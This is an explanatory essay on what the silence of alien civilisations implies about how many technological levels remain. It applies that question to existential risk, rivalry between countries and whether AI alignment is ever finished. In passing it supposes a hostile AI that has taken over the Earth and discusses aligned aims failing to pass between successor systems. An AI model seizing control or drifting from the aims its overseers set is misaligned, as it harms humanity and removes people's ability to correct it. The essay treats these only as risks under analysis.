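Perhaps we see no alien engineering because there are no other civilisations. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying together factors such as the fraction of planets with life, using a single best guess for each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that this method can greatly understate the chance that we are alone. Suppose that nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If you use the average, 0.1, for all nine, you get one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, several may be very small, and the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The paper also combines published guesses in a similar way and finds about a 30% chance that we are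 alone in the galaxy, even though the average number of civilisations is 53 million.

Civilisations might also be common but short-lived. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that if they last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years, several could exist without ever detecting each other. Short lifespans explain the lack of signals better than the lack of visitors. Crawford imagines that a new civilisation appears every year and lasts 1,000 years. Only 1,000 would exist now, probably none within several thousand light years of us, but about 10 billion would have existed over the history of the galaxy, and it would be surprising if none had ever come here.

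*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation's machines could spread without doing anything we would notice. If so, the lack of visible engineering is mainly evidence against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains the lack of visible alien engineering with the "grabby aliens" model, in which civilisations are rare but extremely powerful. The model assumes that life has to get through several very unlikely steps before it can develop technology. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, on planets around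 small, long-lived stars, and humans seem to have arrived very early.

The proposed explanation is that civilisations face a deadline for appearing. Some civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from appearing there. Any civilisation in an empty region must therefore have appeared before others filled it.

We don't see these civilisations because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships arrive only 111 million years later. At a third of the speed of light, we could watch it coming for 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million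 to 2 billion years.

These numbers depend heavily on assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilisation that goes on to expand. The puzzle about our early arrival mostly disappears if there were fewer than three hard steps and long-lived planets are unsuitable for advanced life. But under the model, an empty sky is compatible with civilisations far more powerful than ours. This doesn't show that many levels remain, because very fast ships and self-copying machines might take only two or three.

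### How much the silence should change your mind

A small calculation shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose you think it equally likely that few or many levels remain. Let r be your probability that no other civilisation is close enough for us to see anything it might build, and assume that r doesn't depend on the number of levels. Suppose also that if there is a civilisation close enough, the chance of seeing nothing is 90% when few levels remain and 10% when many do. I made these numbers up, and the 10% is probably too favourable to the view that few levels remain.

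If we have no neighbours, we are certain to see nothing in either case. The silence therefore multiplies the odds that few levels remain by

(r + 0.9(1 − r)) / (r + 0.1(1 − r))

| Prior probability of no visible neighbours (r) | Odds multiplied by | New probability that few levels remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 52% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 50.2% |

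Someone who was sure that we had neighbours would become fairly confident that few levels remain, while someone who already thought we were almost certainly alone would learn practically nothing. In the 30% row, the silence also raises the probability that we have no visible neighbours from 30% to 46%.

The result depends just as much on how visible advanced civilisations would be. If they had a 50% chance of going unnoticed instead of 10%, the figure in the 30% row would fall from 72% to 59%.

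The new results on the Dyson sphere candidates fit Corbet's prediction that nobody will confirm one, but they fit a galaxy with no other civilisations equally well. Stray radio signals from a civilisation much like ours would be better evidence for his view, because an empty galaxy couldn't produce them.

### Large structures and hard problems

Advanced civilisations may easily go unnoticed, because the engineering that astronomers search for mostly requires energy and materials rather than undiscovered principles. A swarm of solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the sun would need an area of about 2.8 × 10²² square metres to catch a tenth of the sun's light. At one kilogram per square metre, the collectors would weigh less than half as much as the Moon. Nobody could build this today, and it would probably take factories that can copy themselves, but solar panels already work in orbit.

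Finding a Dyson sphere would refute Corbet's claim that large-scale engineering is impossible or pointless, but its builders might be only one level ahead of us. A civilisation could also spend a million years on harder and harder problems in medicine or materials while using no more power than humanity does now, and we couldn't detect that work from another star. The absence of huge structures is therefore much better evidence about how much energy civilisations use than about how difficult their problems get.

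We could learn more about difficulty from an alien machine in the solar system, because engineers could take it apart and see whether it relied on anything they didn't understand. Crawford recommends looking for such objects on the Moon and elsewhere, partly because they could have arrived at any time in the past 4.5 billion years. He also suggests searching lunar soil for specks of unusual alloys, which drift between the stars after spacecraft and other structures break up. Finding one would be momentous, but we might learn only that somebody had once built a spacecraft.

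## What the answer changes for the long-term future

Even if nobody ever finds an alien machine, the number of levels left matters for humanity's future. It partly determines whether new technology will keep bringing new dangers, whether latecomers can catch up with whoever is ahead, and whether people will have to make AI safe once or repeatedly.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom thinks this was luck, not careful policy.

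Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive and difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Any science student could soon have worked out how to do it, and governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. A few hundred people who each wanted to destroy a city would have been enough to devastate civilization.

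The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. This means that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed. At present, the police can't reliably stop every small group, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause enormous destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

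If few levels of difficulty remain, few technologies are left to discover. One of them could still destroy civilization, but a civilization that survived them all would have no new kinds of weapon to fear.

A civilization that has reached technological maturity could still be threatened by weapons it already has. A vulnerability opens when someone invents a weapon and closes when someone invents an affordable defence. Bostrom points out that some weapons may have no adequate defence even at technological maturity, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. Endless progress has an advantage here because there is always a chance that a later invention will provide the missing defence, though it could also bring another weapon.

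### The chance of surviving every level

Let p₁ be the chance that the first new level destroys civilisation, p₂ the chance that the second does if civilisation survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving N levels is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If every risk is below 1, the chance of surviving an endless series of levels is above zero only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … adds up to a finite number. The proof has two halves:

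1. For any p, 1 − p is at most e⁻ᵖ. The chance of surviving N levels is therefore at most e to the power −(p₁ + … + p_N). If the sum grows without limit, this falls to zero.
2. If the sum is finite, then beyond some level all the remaining risks add up to less than ½. The chance that any of those levels is fatal can't exceed the sum of their risks, so the chance of surviving them all is more than ½. Only finitely many levels come before them, and civilisation has some chance of surviving each. The total chance is therefore above zero.

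| Risk at each level | Sum of the risks | Chance of surviving every level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for five levels | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 1% for 1,000 levels | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1% for ever | Infinite | 0 |
| 1%, then half as much at each new level | 0.02 | 98.0% |
| 1%, then ½%, ⅓%, ¼% and so on | Infinite | 0 |

A small risk at each level is therefore tolerable if few levels remain, but it eventually proves fatal if it continues forever. Civilization can survive an endless series of levels only if the risk falls fast enough. In the last row, the risk falls towards zero too slowly to avoid eventual catastrophe.

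That row is less alarming than it looks, because the chance of survival would drop to a half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ levels. A tall but finite staircase can be much more dangerous. If four million levels remained, a civilisation would have to keep its average risk to about one in 38 million per level to have a 90% chance of reaching the top. At 1% per level it would almost certainly die on the way, as it would on an endless staircase.

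### The time of perils

Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might go through a "time of perils" soon after inventing powerful technology. Some would learn to limit what they did with it and become safe, and the rest would perish. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the modern version of this idea, that extinction risk will stay high for a few centuries and then fall very low.

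How long humanity can expect to survive depends heavily on whether the risk of extinction falls. If the risk is r in every century, humanity survives an average of (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 4 if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. Thorstad also calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk eventually drops to 0.1%. If the time of perils before that drop lasts two centuries, the cut is worth as much as 16 extra centuries like this one. If it lasts ten, the cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1, because humanity would almost certainly go extinct in a later century before the risk dropped.

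Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who think it is high now usually attribute it to powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. He considers three reasons to expect safety anyway.

One is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people might ignore the other 95% when it decides how much to spend on preventing extinction. Uniting the world would correct that, but it would make prevention at most twenty times as important to whoever decides.

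Another is that richer societies spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. In a model by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, this can drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most, such as engineered diseases and hostile AI, come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it.

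The last of the three, settling other planets, would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the combined risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and the total risk at 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth.

None of these reasons relies on technology running out, so the view that few levels remain adds another. If it is right, new dangers would stop arriving once new technologies did. The view also weakens Thorstad's point that future technology will be far more powerful than ours. But it helps only if civilisation passes the remaining levels quickly and the dangers left at the top are small. Even with a risk of 0.1% per century, a civilisation has only an even chance of lasting 69,000 years. It could have a chance of lasting forever only if the risks in all future centuries added up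 to a finite number.

If the levels are endless, safety has to improve faster than danger grows. A comment in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and at a fast enough rate. If risk fell exponentially from level to level, its sum would be finite, as in the table row where the risk halves. However, nobody has shown that safety research will reduce risk this way for technologies that don't exist yet.

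Spreading out could also work in the very long run. Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance of being destroyed at every level, independently of the others, and each one that survives founds another before the next level. If q is the chance that a settlement and all its descendants eventually die out, then

q = 0.01 + 0.99q²

The smaller solution, about 0.01, is the right one here, so civilisation would have a 99% chance of lasting for ever, although no single settlement would ever become safer. Thorstad accepts that distance may protect people who live many light years apart, but spreading that far would take many thousands of years. The calculation also fails if a danger can spread with the settlers from star to star.

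For the next few centuries, a tall but finite staircase is as dangerous as an endless one, and the risk depends mostly on how many levels people climb in that time. Climbing ten levels in a century, with a 1% risk at each, gives a total risk of 9.6%. Climbing half as fast would roughly halve the risk per century, but it wouldn't change the risk per level unless people used the extra time to prepare. Bostrom recommends trying to develop defences before the weapons they protect against, which could also lower the risk at each level. On a tall staircase, people would have to keep doing this for a very long time.

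### Whether rivals end up equal

Suppose five levels remain, each takes 20 years, and one country is 40 years behind another. The leader reaches the top after 100 years and the follower after 140. From then on, their technology is equally advanced.

Vinding makes a similar argument about whole civilisations in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*. He suggests that civilisations that had never met might have very similar machines once their technology reached its physical limits, because they would face the same constraints and few designs would be best. Evolution has similarly produced eyes several times, and people in different parts of the world invented farming and writing independently. He estimates that humanity could reach the limits of computing within about 250 years if current growth continued.

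Civilisations with equally good technology could still differ greatly in power. With equally good computers, one with the energy of ten stars can do ten times as much computing as one with the energy of a single star. Vinding expects mature civilisations to differ mainly in how much space they control, what they know, which algorithms they run and what they value. He concludes that it may make more sense to improve values and institutions than to speed up technology, because technology is likely to reach the same level anyway.

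This convergence depends on the leader letting the follower catch up. Vinding thinks an older civilisation might study a younger one closely and then permanently halt its development before it became a threat. Even a peaceful leader could use its 40-year lead to take most of the resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the first country to build industry in space could therefore become vastly richer than the others without attacking anyone. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, and equal technology would preserve the leader's advantage.

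If difficulty has no ceiling, there is no top level where a follower can finally catch up with the leader, but a lead still lasts only if copying is slow. If the leader takes 20 years to climb each level, a country that is always 40 years behind stays two levels behind. If the leader speeds up to one level a year and copying still takes 40 years, the gap grows to 40 levels. If copying takes a week, there is hardly any gap.

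Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how an economic lead could grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But machines that can do all the work could build more machines, and growth might then get faster as an economy got bigger. A simple formula for this is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, k is a constant and t is time. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, it is three times as large by the time the smaller one has grown by a third, and six times as large by the time the smaller one has grown by two thirds. The formula eventually gives an infinite economy, so it can only describe a limited period. That also means that a lead could grow in this way on a short staircase, as long as the growth had not yet run out.

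The formula leaves out trade and copying. If smaller economies trade with each other, they can grow together like one large economy, so Forethought thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Copying is a bigger obstacle. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign manufacturers would then learn to make the new machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

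However, copying can be very slow even when nobody tries to prevent it. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that spying and leaks happen at a human pace. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, ideas would not leak out 100 times faster. A three-year delay would then equal 300 years of progress at the old speed. This objection is strong if people do the copying, but much weaker if the followers have AI systems that can work out how a new machine was made.

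If four million levels remained and each took 20 years, climbing the staircase would take 80 million years. Rivals might become technological equals at the top, but by then the leader would have had time to settle the galaxy, at least by the faster estimates. For anyone planning over centuries, catching up is therefore no more likely on a tall but finite staircase than on an endless one. Catching up would require fast copying or an agreement to share resources.

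### Whether making AI safe is ever finished

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people want them to have. Many researchers treat it as a problem that someone could solve for good. Hänni disagrees in *alignment is infinite*, and separates some small alignment problems from a big one.

The small problems are finite. One is to safely create a system smarter than present-day humanity, and another is to end the current period of high risk from AI. Hänni thinks people can solve both, though not necessarily by building a better AI. Humanity a year from now will know more than humanity today, so it counts as a smarter system. People could end the period of high risk by agreeing to ban AI smarter than they are.

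The big problem is to make things go well while minds keep getting better at thinking. Hänni's argument that this one never ends goes roughly as follows:

1. There is no end to the new ways of thinking that a growing civilisation could adopt.
2. To handle a new way of thinking well, you usually have to study that one in particular.
3. You can rarely study it properly until it is already in use, or nearly so.
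4. No fixed set of rules written in advance can therefore handle them all, and the work has to continue for as long as minds keep improving.

The third step has some good historical examples. Hardly anyone in 1900 could have foreseen the internet, let alone worked out how to manage it, and people who lived before language could not have prepared for it.

The first step applies the infinite staircase view to thinking, and Hänni mostly asserts it. Even if there are always new ways of thinking to find, perhaps only a few of them will ever be dangerous. Hänni accepts that some ways of becoming more capable are probably safer than others, and that learning more geometry is not like building an AI to do advanced mathematics for you.

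Hänni adds that if alignment is finite, people would solve it only at about the time they finished mathematics and technology, when they would no longer need a more intelligent system's help. This seems too strong, because engineers build safe bridges without a complete theory of physics, and people might likewise learn enough to make a very capable system safe long before they finished mathematics. If five levels remained, they might have to solve alignment five times and could then keep the last design.

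One reply to the whole argument is that people only have to align one AI system, because it could align its successor, which could align the next. The work would never end, but AI systems would do it. Hänni admits that this position is possible, but expects such a future to contain almost nothing meaningfully human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more practical reason for caution, which is that some of the challenges will arrive before any aligned superintelligence exists to help with them.

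The right aims also have to survive every succession from one system to the next. If each system has a 99.9% chance of passing them on, the chance that they survive 1,000 successions is only 37%. If difficulty has no ceiling and the successions never end, the aims can last only if the chances of failure add up to a finite sum, as the risks of extinction must. The sum might be finite, because a more able system could be better at checking its successor, but the successor would also be more able and so perhaps harder to check.

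Another reply is that a civilisation could stop at a stable end state, with one well-tested kind of mind in charge and no further changes to how it thinks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how this might be possible. People have copied scriptures and constitutions unchanged for centuries, and AI could let them copy a whole government's values just as exactly. The paper lists this among the dangers because a bad government could last as long as a good one.

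A civilisation that stopped advancing would give up little if few levels of difficulty remained, but it would give up all the gains from higher levels if they never ran out. Hänni thinks almost any set of values would favour continuing, with rare exceptions such as a mind that only wanted to turn planets into diamond. A civilisation that stopped would also have to prevent rivals from continuing and overtaking it. A stable end state is therefore much easier to justify as a goal, and to protect from enemies, if the levels run out.

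If problems have many levels of difficulty but not infinitely many, there would be a last system to make safe, but nobody alive in the next few centuries would see it. People would have to return to alignment at each new level, and the first system they aligned would need to be good at continuing that work, or at knowing when to stop. Even if there were only a few levels, people might not recognise the last one when they reached it, so they would have reason to keep checking for another level for some time after the work was done.
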